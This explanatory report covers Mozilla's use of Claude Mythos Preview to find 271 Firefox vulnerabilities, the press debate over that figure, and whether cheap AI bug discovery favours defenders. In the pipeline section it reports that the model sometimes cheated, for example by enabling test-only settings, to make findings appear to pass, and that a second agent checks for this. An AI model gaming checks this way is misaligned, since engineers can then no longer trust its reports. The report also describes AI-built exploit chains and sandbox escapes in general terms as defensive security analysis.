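# The security community's response to Claude Mythos Preview's Firefox findings, and whether AI bug discovery favours defenders

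## What Mozilla did and announced in spring 2026

Mozilla makes Firefox, an open-source web browser with hundreds of millions of users. On 21 April 2026 it released version 150 and announced that the update fixed 271 vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to make software do something it should not allow. Mozilla had found them with Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it would not offer the model to the general public because criminals could also use it to find flaws. In the blog post announcing the fixes, *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla also wrote that defenders now had a chance to win "decisively". Security researchers, journalists and maintainers of other open-source projects have argued about that claim since.

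A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day. Anyone can then learn of it, and it remains on every machine whose owner has not updated.

### How people found browser bugs before

Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code. Much of it is in C++, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. A mistake there can let a malicious web page read or overwrite data it should not have access to. Mozilla has written newer parts in Rust, which prevents many of these mistakes, but it says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++.

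For years the main automated way to find such slips was fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but its coverage is uneven because some parts of a browser are much harder to reach with machine-made input than others. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a technical post Mozilla published after the announcement, describes a Firefox flaw that fuzzers missed for years, even though a tiny test page can show it. The flaw appeared only when an HTML table used a particular rare setting and had more than 65,535 rows, at which point a number outgrew the space the code had set aside for it.

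Skilled people find bugs of this sort by reading the source code and working out what it would do in unusual circumstances, which is slow work that few people do well. Mozilla employs an internal team to attack its own browser, and it pays outsiders who report flaws. Its *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for the most serious kind of finding and up to $3,000 for most other vulnerabilities that Mozilla rates "high". To be paid, a researcher needs a proof of concept, a test case that shows the flaw is real, typically by making the browser crash. The researcher does not have to supply an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain control or data.

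Mozilla never expected these methods to find every vulnerability. It said it aimed to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to use them on ordinary targets. Through 2025 it shipped roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month.

### Why one bug is rarely enough

Firefox's design explains the size of the $20,000 reward for a "sandbox escape". Firefox runs each website in a separate process with few privileges, called a sandbox. A more powerful parent process runs the browser's own interface and has the user's full rights on the computer. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that draws web pages controls only one sandboxed process, for one site, and still cannot freely read the user's files. Getting further takes a second flaw, at the boundary between the sandbox and the parent process,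 and sometimes more, because the operating system adds its own defences, such as randomising the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict it.

Security people call a working sequence of this kind an exploit chain. Brian Grinstead, one of Mozilla's most senior engineers, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* that a single vulnerability, even one with a high rating, "is not enough to hack Firefox". A large number of vulnerabilities therefore doesn't by itself mean that a browser can be hacked. Chains are hard to build, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the model had built one for an unnamed browser, joining four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

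### From February to May

The Firefox work began as a way of testing models. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic noticed that their model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the harder test they tried next. They collected old Firefox vulnerabilities and asked the newer Claude Opus 4.6 to find them again in old versions of the code. It found a high share of them, but information about those bugs might have been in its training data. The team therefore had it search the current version of Firefox, where any flaw it found would have to be new.

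The Anthropic team started with the JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Three Anthropic researchers checked the finding, and the team filed it with Mozilla along with a suggested fix. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla's engineers asked for all the crashes in bulk, including ones that Anthropic had not checked and was not sure mattered for security.

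In two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, every report described a real bug, though most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities. Mozilla counted 22 as security-sensitive and rated 14 of those high, equal to almost a fifth of the high-rated Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla wrote in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that some of the 90 lesser bugs were of a kind that fuzzing also finds, while others were logic errors that its fuzzers had never caught. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla had mobilised much as it would for a security incident. Most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148 on 24 February, and both organisations published their accounts on 6 March.

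Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox. The researchers gave it the vulnerabilities and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them and that this favoured defenders for now, but they doubted that the advantage would last.

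About a month later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exploit experiment with it, on the same JavaScript engine flaws, they got 181 working exploits, up from 2. Mozilla had already fixed those flaws, and an exploit for the JavaScript engine is only one part of a full attack on the browser. Even so, the increase helps to explain why Anthropic restricted access. Under the programme set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use the model for defensive work, as could more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic reasoned that models of similar ability would spread before long, and that the makers of important software should get a head start.

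Mozilla is not among Glasswing's named partners. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that Mozilla worked with Anthropic directly and was not formally part of Glasswing. In its announcement, Mozilla attributed its access to a "continued collaboration" that began with the Opus 4.6 reports.

Since February, Mozilla's engineers had built their own system for finding bugs with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens more vulnerabilities that they found and fixed after Anthropic's first batch. They then put an early version of Mythos Preview into the same system, and this first evaluation led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150. The official advisory that Mozilla (2026) published the same day had only a few dozen entries, because Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find.

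Mozilla published the technical post on 7 May, describing how the work was organised. It also made twelve of the bug reports public early, as evidence for what it had said in April. Mozilla normally keeps the details of security bugs private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

### How the pipeline works

Mozilla had tried to find bugs with language models before. Its engineers gave risky code to earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and asked them to list vulnerabilities. The models produced too many plausible reports that turned out to be wrong, and an engineer has to spend real time on each of those before dismissing it. What changed matters between then and 2026 was partly better models and partly a better harness, the software around a model that gives it code, tools and instructions, and checks its findings by running tests. (People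 disagree about how much credit each deserves. Grinstead splits it about evenly.)

The process begins with choosing a file. In Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, Grinstead explains that running a model on the whole of Firefox works badly, so a language model first scores and ranks files, and engineers add their own judgement about where to look. Anthropic's researchers use a similar ranking, from 1 for a file that only defines constants to 5 for one that, for example, takes in raw data from the internet.

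The harness then starts a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of the Firefox source code, and assigns it one file. The core of the prompt states that the file contains a bug and instructs the model to find it and write a test case that triggers it. Because the prompt assumes a bug even when the file has none, the model could easily invent one.

In that step the model has to prove that the bug is real. It writes a test, runs it against Firefox, checks the result and tries again, long after a person would have given up. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when the program touches memory that it should not. Grinstead explains in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the harness keeps the model working until AddressSanitizer reports an error.

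A sandbox escape assumes that an attacker has already taken over a sandboxed process. To imitate this, the model may alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. The altered copies are used to produce bug reports and never enter the real product, and the harness destroys the virtual machine after each run.

The pipeline discards findings that don't reproduce. A second agent also checks whether the first one cheated, such as by turning on a test-only setting. Grinstead said that fewer than 15 false findings had slipped through in total, nearly all involving roughly that kind of cheating, and that his team adjusts the harness after each one. That is a very low number beside 271, but he also said it depends on having a clear definition of success. Memory errors come with one, but a mistake in the browser's rules about which site may see which data may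 not crash anything, so the harness would need another test.

The remaining work is more like ordinary software maintenance. The pipeline compares each finding with known bugs and removes duplicates. Engineers then triage the rest, deciding how serious each bug is and who should deal with it. They judge severity mainly by the type of crash. Mozilla prefers to assume that any such memory error could be exploitable with enough effort, so engineers spend their time fixing more of them instead of building exploits to see whether an attack would succeed. One person writes a fix, another reviews it, and others test and release it. Models can draft patches, but Mozilla does not ship them automatically. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which Mozilla says involved "long days over the last few months".

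One of the twelve published reports illustrates the kind of bug found. It describes a flaw in Firefox's code for XSLT, an old language for converting documents from one format into another. The code keeps a lookup table, and when the table gets too full, the program moves it to a new block of memory and frees the old one. But a document could trigger a second call to the lookup function before the first had finished. If the second call made the table move, the first was left with the address of an entry in the freed memory. This is a use-after-free, like the first bug that Opus 4.6 had found. It had been in the code for 20 years, and Mozilla rated it "sec-high", its label for serious flaws that normal browsing could trigger.

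### What the models could not get past

Mozilla's engineers also read the logs of failed attempts and found one pattern that pleased them more than the bugs did. Firefox's interface is largely written in JavaScript and runs in the privileged parent process. JavaScript objects inherit much of their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so changing a prototype affects every object that relies on it. In recent years, several outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the parent process, which made trusted code act on values the attacker had chosen. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default, so that nothing could alter them, rather than repairing each hole separately.

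The models tried this route many times, and according to Help Net Security the frozen prototypes blocked every attempt. Brian Honan, a security consultant interviewed by the publication, took this as support for the old advice to build security into software at the design stage. It is decent evidence for that advice, because a change Mozilla made because of a few human researchers also stopped the models' repeated attempts. However, the logs cover only the routes the models tried, and the models did better on others. Several of the twelve published reports describe ways for a compromised sandboxed process to attack the parent process, and one describes a way out of RLBox, a separate sandbox that Mozilla puts around code from outside libraries.

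## What the number 271 counts, and how the press reported it

When Mozilla announced on 21 April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities, it did not list them or indicate how serious they were. Readers could check the number only against the official advisory for the release, which had 41 entries, three of which mentioned Claude. Mozilla did not explain the apparent mismatch until its technical post of 7 May, and by then people had come up with their own, mostly unflattering explanations.

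### Why the advisory had only 41 entries

Each entry in a Mozilla advisory has a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, but one CVE does not always stand for one bug. Readers may have expected the new findings to add 271 entries, because Axios reported in March that Mozilla had issued 22 CVEs for the 22 security-sensitive bugs that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6.

In SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, the reporter Eduard Kovacs counted more than 40 CVEs, only three of which Mozilla credited to Claude. He inferred that many of the 271 were probably low in severity or not serious enough to get a public CVE. They might, for instance, be bugs in code that no attacker could exploit, or small changes to harden the browser. This was a reasonable guess given what Mozilla had published by then. OODA Loop's news brief, also titled *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox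 Vulnerabilities*, repeated it but wrongly suggested that the release fixed only about 40 of the 271 bugs.

The blog post *You're smarter than this* was less polite. It counted 41 vulnerabilities in the same advisory: nine rated high, 18 moderate and 11 low, plus three that affected both Firefox and Mozilla's email program, Thunderbird. It demanded to know whether the true number was "271 or 3", and said that, judging by the advisories, the older Opus 4.6 had done a better job than Mythos Preview.

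The count of 41 was right. (Mozilla has since added two entries, both for bugs that its own fuzzing team reported.) But the last three of the 41, whose titles begin with "Memory safety bugs", are what Mozilla calls rollup CVEs. Each is one identifier for many bugs that Mozilla's own staff found. A bug that an outsider reports gets its own CVE, with the outsider's name on it.

So how a bug is listed depends on who reported it, not on how serious it is. Each vulnerability that Anthropic's researchers found with Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla got its own entry, while those that Mozilla's engineers found with Mythos Preview went into the rollups under the engineers' names. In the advisory, Mozilla credits all three rollups to groups of its own people, including Grinstead and Christian Holler, who both worked on the pipeline and co-wrote the May post.

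The three entries that mention Claude credit seven people "using Claude from Anthropic", without naming a version of the model. Mozilla said in May that Anthropic's team had sent in those bugs a couple of months earlier and that they were not part of the 271. Anyone who took them to be Mythos Preview's whole contribution was therefore counting bugs from a different batch.

Mozilla also pointed out that some browser makers assign no CVEs at all to bugs they find themselves. That makes the number of CVEs a poor way to compare browsers, or to compare an outside audit with an inside one. (Mozilla has since changed how it lists these bugs.)

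### How the numbers add up

According to Mozilla, the three rollups in Firefox 150 contained 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had already posted the same three sizes, with the first two swapped, in a thread about the April announcement. The explanation was already available in the relevant entries in April.

The total is higher than 271 because Mozilla's staff also find bugs by fuzzing, reading code, and running other models in the same pipeline. If all of Mythos Preview's 271 bugs are in the rollups, as Mozilla's explanation implies, these other methods account for the remaining 45.

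The advisory also lists the versions that each group of bugs affected. The 55 were present in Firefox 115, a long-term support version from 2023, so they date from that year or earlier. The 107 were in the newer long-term support version, Firefox 140, but not in 115. Mozilla lists only Firefox 149, the version just before the fixes, for the largest group, the 154. That suggests nearly half of the 316 were in fairly new code, although Mozilla may have decided not to add some fixes to older versions. Either way, the 15-year-old and 20-year-old bugs that Mozilla chose to publish may not be typical.

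In May, Mozilla also reported that it had fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. That total includes the 271, another 41 that outside researchers reported, and 111 that Mozilla's staff found. Mozilla said the 111 divide roughly into thirds but didn't give exact figures.

| How Mozilla learned of the bugs it fixed in April | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, with the fix in Firefox 150 | 271 |
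| Reports from outside researchers | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, with the fix in another release | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

Mythos Preview therefore found a little over 300 of the 423 bugs fixed in April, and the pipeline as a whole found about four fifths. The remaining 78 or so are still about three times as many as Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025. Some of the outside researchers may also have used AI. Mozilla mentions a significant rise in outside reports over the preceding months but does not say how people found the bugs.

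The figure of 41 outside reports fits the advisories fairly well. The Firefox 150 advisory originally had 38 single entries, and a week later the Firefox 150.0.1 advisory (Mozilla, 2026) listed at least one more, along with another rollup.

Outsiders still cannot work out the figure of 271 from this information. The rollups mix Mythos Preview's bugs with those found by fuzzing and other models, so Mozilla is the only source for the division into 271 and 45. The advisory and the rollup sizes do show that there were enough bugs for 271 to be possible, which the sceptics had doubted.

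### What the severity ratings mean

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low. These ratings give little support to SecurityWeek's guess. A third of the bugs were rated below sec-high, but only 4% were in the lowest category, and the small number of CVEs did not indicate how severe the bugs were.

The ratings mostly describe what it would take to trigger a bug. For a sec-high bug, ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page is enough. A sec-moderate bug would be rated sec-high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated first. A sec-low bug is a nuisance that is far from harming the user, such as a crash that an attacker can't exploit. Mozilla reserves a fourth rating, sec-critical, for bugs that are technically equal to sec-high but that somebody has already made public or used in an attack. None of the 271 was rated sec-critical.

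Mozilla bases a sec-high rating on the type of crash and assumes the worst, so the rating does not mean that an attacker could have used the bug against Firefox. Mozilla does this because an engineer who wrongly dismisses a bug as harmless leaves users exposed, while overrating a bug only leads to a fix that was needed anyway.

The bugs in the twelve reports Mozilla published vary widely in how much they would help an attacker. In one, a compromised sandboxed process could send any image to the privileged parent process as a browser wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. That helps an attacker only if the image decoder also has a flaw, which Mozilla calls "hypothetical". Another bug is triggered only when a user selects a colour, so the model altered Firefox's colour picker to imitate a selection. A third looks far more dangerous. An error in how Firefox optimises WebAssembly, a format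 for running compiled programs in web pages, could let an attacker read and write memory at will, but even that would give the attacker control of only one sandboxed process.

Nobody outside Mozilla can say how many of the 271 would have been useful in a real attack, and Mozilla probably can't either. Anthropic's 181 working exploits do not show how many, because they used JavaScript engine flaws from the earlier work with Opus 4.6.

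### The argument on Hacker News

After the May post, a reader on Hacker News argued that Mozilla should not have used the word "vulnerability". The reader said a bug becomes a vulnerability only when somebody has shown that it has consequences for security, and until then is at most a "potential vulnerability". The reader thought the 271 valid bugs Mythos Preview had found were impressive enough without the label.

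A Firefox engineer replied that Mozilla's "vulnerability" means roughly what the reader meant by "potential vulnerability". The engineer wrote that the 271 were "absolutely not" all exploitable, but they were all security bugs by the standard Mozilla had applied for years. If that standard inflated the number for Mythos Preview, it had inflated the earlier numbers too, so the rise in the monthly totals was real.

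This is a good answer about the rise in fixes. Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. If only one in ten of these bugs was exploitable throughout, April still had at least fourteen times as many exploitable bugs as a month in 2025. But the share may have been higher or lower in April, because the new pipeline searches different code from the fuzzers and finds different kinds of mistakes. The reply also doesn't support reading 271 as a count of ways to break into Firefox.

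The engineer said that while Mythos Preview was still secret, Mozilla hid some bug reports that it would normally have left public. It gave those a different label, "sec-other", and left them out of the 271.

Another reader was suspicious of Mozilla's statement in the rollup entries that "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption", and asked whether "some" implied that most showed none. A Mozilla developer answered that the wording is standard and years older than Mythos Preview, and that almost all of the bugs the model found did show such evidence. The model had also written a proof of concept for every bug that crashed Firefox with a memory error.

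A further comment from Mozilla's side gave a slightly different description, a guess that many of the bugs were found through assertions, which are checks that programmers build into test versions of a program to stop it when something supposedly impossible happens. Developers of Firefox's JavaScript engine nearly always treat a failed assertion as serious, but it usually isn't memory corruption in itself. The May post doesn't break the bugs down by type, so it doesn't show which description fits better.

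Commenters agree that the findings lean towards memory errors, which the pipeline can confirm most easily, so the 271 may be weak evidence about other kinds of flaw. An engineer on the JavaScript engine was most impressed by bugs in which Firefox checks something and acts on the result later. The model had found a clever way to make the result untrue in between.

### Whether they were "zero-days"

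Mozilla titled its April post *The zero-days are numbered*, but in the text it called the 271 bugs "vulnerabilities". Others called them zero-days, including Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, who titled his post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

Strictly speaking, the 271 flaws were no longer zero-days by the time people read the headline. Mozilla's own staff had found them, and Mozilla announced the number the same week it released the fixes. For anyone who had not yet updated, they had become N-days. Each was arguably a zero-day until Mozilla found it, and would have been one in the fullest sense if an attacker had found it first. Journalists had already used the term this broadly for Mythos Preview's other discoveries, which Anthropic numbered in the thousands.

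Many people know the term "zero-day" from news about attacks, where it usually means that attackers are already exploiting a flaw with no fix. Mozilla reported nothing of the kind. It would have rated such a bug sec-critical, and none of the bugs had that rating. Mozilla also had not tested which of the bugs were exploitable, so "271 zero-days" suggests much more than it had found. "271 previously unknown security bugs" would have been accurate.

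*You're smarter than this* made a related complaint about Mozilla's own wording. Mozilla's April announcement said that Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 "security-sensitive bugs" and that Mythos Preview had found 271 "vulnerabilities". *You're smarter than this* argued that these were very different things and that Mozilla should have defined its terms. Mozilla does seem to have used both phrases for the same thing, since it had given the 22 bugs CVEs as well. But a reader in April had no way to know that, and a sentence of explanation would have avoided much of the argument.

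Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, picked out Mozilla's phrase "initial evaluation" and concluded that 271 was a minimum and that later runs would find more. The May figures support this, since Mythos Preview had found a few dozen more bugs that Mozilla fixed in other April releases. Another reader, Miguel Farah, thought that so many bugs pointed to poor code, but that is harder to support without a similar search of another browser.

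### What the coverage stressed and left out

Most of the April reports were based on Mozilla's announcement, and they differed mainly in how critically they treated it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* was largely uncritical, repeating Holley's claims about the model's ability and about defenders winning without mentioning severity or the advisory. It also wrote that Mythos Preview had identified the vulnerabilities "in Firefox 150", but the bugs were in Firefox 149 and earlier, and version 150 fixed them. Its only note of caution was a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to the model without permission.

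Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) first ran with "271 zero-day vulnerabilities" in its headline. Other copies have "security" in place of "zero-day", so the editors seem to have changed it. The article itself was more careful. It noted that Holley had not gone into detail about severity, and it mentioned an ongoing debate over whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal improvement. But it said the model found the bugs "simply by analyzing" source code, which leaves out the harness and all its testing, neither of which Mozilla had yet described publicly.

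In *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* (heise), the German technology site heise likewise mentioned the debate over whether Anthropic was restricting the model out of honest concern, as clever publicity, or because it lacked the computing resources for a wider release. It concluded that whether AI could really find every flaw remained to be seen. But it reported one of Mozilla's claims in a stronger form. Holley had written that for a well-defended program, "just one such bug would have been red-alert in 2025", while heise wrote that each of the 271 would have justified a red alert.

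Neither version fits well with Mozilla's own figures. Mozilla fixed more than 70 bugs rated high in 2025, and it cannot have treated every one as an emergency. Eleven of the 271 were only sec-low. Holley may have been thinking of the most alarming finds, such as the sandbox escapes, but the announcement doesn't make that distinction. Help Net Security also quoted the line without comment.

SecurityWeek's report stood out from other coverage in April because Kovacs read the advisory. It also gave prominence to Mozilla's statement that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, which more excited coverage tended to play down. The report's conclusion about severity was mistaken, but it addressed a good question that Mozilla's announcement had not answered.

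LWN, a news site for Linux and free software developers, published two paragraphs of Mozilla's post under the title *Firefox*, with a one-sentence introduction and no analysis (LWN, 2026). One reader asked how many false reports Mozilla had thrown away, since 271 real bugs out of 27,100 claimed would be much less impressive. Another suspected Mozilla of being deliberately evasive about every statistic except the number of fixes, and hoped it would eventually publish how many reports it had received and rejected. Grinstead later answered part of this with a count of the false findings that got through the pipeline.

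An LWN reader who had worked in AI research raised a different problem. Mozilla had not run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code under the same conditions, so the number could not show how much better the new model was. Someone replied that Mozilla had provided a baseline, namely the 22 vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6. Ars Technica, heise and Help Net Security had all set 271 beside 22 as well. But the 22 came from two weeks of work by Anthropic's researchers, before Mozilla had built its own pipeline. Mozilla's engineers then found dozens more with the same older model, so a comparison of 22 with 271 makes the difference between the models look larger than it was. (Others in the thread argued over a post by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, who thought Anthropic's own documents did not support its publicity.)

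The May post gave reporters much more information. *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April* (heise) led with the new total of 423 and compared it with the previous two years. That comparison slightly overstates the increase, since 423 fixes would have taken between 14 and 21 months at Mozilla's 2025 rate. The article was otherwise more informative than heise's first. It explained that an attacker needs a second vulnerability to use a sandbox escape, and it reported that Mozilla expected to find more hidden bugs. It also questioned whether other software makers would search and repair their programs as quickly, and noted that Chrome had also recently fixed an unusually large number of flaws.

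Heise left out the division of the 271 into 180, 80 and 11, which would have helped readers most in judging the April headlines. In September, SecurityWeek's story still included its inference about minor bugs, without a correction.

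## The case that cheap bug discovery favours defenders

In Mozilla's April announcement, Bobby Holley argued that cheap bug discovery would end a long period in which attackers had the advantage. Much of that argument would hold even if only a few dozen of the 271 bugs counted in the announcement could have helped an attacker, because it is about who benefits when everyone can find bugs cheaply.

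Holley reasons roughly as follows. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Automated tools missed flaws that only scarce experts could find, which gave attackers with money an advantage. AI models now find what those experts find. The flaws are finite and people can understand them, so defenders who find and fix them all will gain the advantage.

### One flaw against all of them

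Mozilla describes security up to now as "offensively-dominant", because an attacker needs just "one chink in the armor". A browser has a limited number of places to attack, but there were too many for its makers to check thoroughly with the tools they had.

The idea is an old one. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on it in 2001. He imagined a program with a million bugs, an attacker who finds one of them in a year of part-time work, and a defender with enormous resources who finds 100,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is still only 10%. After ten years the defender will have it, but by then the attacker has nine more, and the software's maker has long since stopped reading the defender's reports. (Anderson seems to have slipped here. The testing hours he gives the defender would turn up 10,000 bugs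 and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.)

The trap depends on different testers finding different bugs. Anderson considered a few ways out, such as a single change that removes a whole class of bugs, or a security-critical core small enough to search completely. Mozilla's frozen prototypes are an example of the first kind of change. Holley is in effect proposing to search the whole program, which Anderson did not think possible for anything large.

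In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor rejects the idea that an attacker needs only one flaw. Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it pays, even if it remains possible. A sandbox raises the cost by forcing attackers to chain several flaws together. This argument fits Firefox better than the one-flaw idea does, because an attacker needs a complete chain and Mozilla can stop each chain by breaking any one link.

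### Scarce experts

Fuzzers missed some bugs, and the few people who could find them by reading source code worked slowly. Holley argues that this favoured attackers, who can spend months of costly human effort finding a single bug, while defenders must protect a whole browser. Once a machine can find the same bug cheaply, the attacker's investment is much riskier, because Mozilla may find and fix the bug at any time.

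Exploit prices suggest that the expertise was scarce. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2024 price list from Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. Those prices were for exclusive, working attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the $20,000 Mozilla pays for a report of a sandbox escape.

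That difference between an attack and a report also supports Holley's conclusion. Pesoli and colleagues point out that defenders can act on much less than attackers can. Mozilla can fix a bug once it has a test case that crashes the browser, whereas an attacker has to turn the crash into a reliable exploit and combine it with other flaws. If AI made only discovery easier, defenders would gain more from it. But their advantage shrinks as models get better at writing exploits, and the 181 exploits that Mythos Preview produced suggest that this is already happening.

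For most other software, though, the shortage of experts probably protected defenders. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, takes up Adam Chlipala's argument that the best defence most code had was that it wasn't worth an expert's time. Cheap discovery removes that defence. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, reach a similar conclusion about organisations with old software and few security staff, arguing that attackers have had plenty of vulnerable targets but too few skilled people. Holley's point about experts therefore applies to a browser, which well-funded attackers were already studying, but not to a small manufacturer's stock-control system, which an attacker may well be the first to search thoroughly.

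### Finding what the experts find

Holley wrote that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. He based this on Mozilla's years of experience with the work of top researchers. In TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* (2026), Grinstead said the model was finding more sandbox flaws than human researchers ever had.

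This is good evidence that the model can find every *kind* of bug that experts find. But the conclusion also depends on defenders finding nearly every bug of each kind. A commenter on Schneier's blog, posting as "somebody", objected that AI may be good at finding some bugs but bad at finding all of them, which would favour attackers. Mozilla's results can't settle this, because nobody knows which bugs remain in Firefox.

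### A finite number of flaws

Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. This matters because defenders could never be sure of finishing if each new model uncovered a kind of flaw that nobody had imagined. Some commentators predict that this will happen, but Holley argues that programmers design software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct. Holley describes such software as "complex, but not arbitrarily complex" and concludes that "the defects are finite".

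Any program that stays the same has a finite number of flaws. How much this helps defenders depends on how many there are and how quickly new ones are introduced. Murphy and Stone note that real systems keep changing, and that even bug fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. The Firefox 150 rollups are weak evidence of the same problem, since the largest group of bugs may have been in fairly recent code.

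Holley warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs may then become more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. He calls human-comprehensible code essential, especially in browsers and operating systems. His forecast therefore depends on how software companies write code as well as how they search it for bugs, and cheap AI programming gives them a strong reason to accept code that people can't understand.

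Faster bug discovery may not always help defenders, according to a model from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The model describes discovery by how fast testers find bugs at first and how quickly that rate falls. If the rate falls quickly, faster testing uses up the supply of bugs, perhaps before the software is released. If it falls slowly, as it tends to with human testers because they are more creative, faster testing may only give attackers more flaws to use and defenders more to repair. CSET concluded that defenders should want tools that speed up discovery without adding creativity.

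Holley's best evidence for the model is that it matches creative human researchers, which puts it in the group CSET worried about. The two views are compatible only if there are few enough bugs for even a creative searcher to find them all. Mozilla had evidently not found all of Firefox's by November, when Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still finding and fixing security bugs with frontier models.

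### What Mozilla observed and what it predicted

Mozilla observed that one model found many bugs in one browser, that they were the kinds of bugs human experts find, and that its engineers could fix them in a few months. The claim that attackers have historically had the advantage is a fairly conventional judgement about the whole industry. Holley's other claims are predictions that future models won't find new kinds of flaw, that defenders will be able to find all the bugs, and that other teams will cope as Mozilla's did.

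The last of these is a lot to expect. Holley told other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else", and few software projects have as many people to reassign as Mozilla did.

"Win" also has a narrow meaning here, because even flawless software would not stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing credentials such as passwords in 22%, and by phishing in 16%.

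### Others who agree, and their conditions

Schneier quoted Mozilla's claim about winning decisively and commented, "They're right." He thinks the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Holley's post contains almost nothing about getting patches to users, although attackers can study a published fix to learn how to attack people who haven't installed it.

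A day earlier, Schneier had given a more cautious answer in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), written with Barath Raghavan for Schneier on Security. They thought the technology would favour "the defense eventually, probably". They distinguished systems by how easy they are to patch and how easy their bugs are to verify. Phones, browsers and major internet services do well on both counts. Industrial equipment and internet-connected fridges may never get a patch, and in a large cloud system of thousands of interacting services it can be hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real. Schneier and Raghavan would put unpatchable devices behind strict firewalls, and they warned of perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before things settle down.

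Firefox is close to the best case on this scheme. Mozilla controls the code and the updates, and a memory error gives its pipeline a clear signal that a bug is real. Schneier and Raghavan would therefore expect Firefox to benefit even if many other systems were about to become less safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument about finite bugs at an event that TechCrunch reported on in May. "There are only so many bugs to find," he said, adding that the world could end up better off than it started "if we handle this right". Amodei's company sells the models that find the bugs, so his optimism counts for less than Schneier's. Anthropic's researchers were more guarded when they announced Mythos Preview. They noted that people had once feared fuzzers would help attackers, and that fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. They expected language models to go the same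 way, but thought attackers might benefit first if AI companies released them carelessly.

Grinstead made the weakest claim of anyone on this side. He told TechCrunch that the tool is useful to both attackers and defenders, that having it "shifts the advantage a little bit to defense", and that "nobody knows the answer to this yet". Only about two weeks earlier, Holley had written of winning decisively. Grinstead's view is closer to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which said in February that it was uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and that the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to models.

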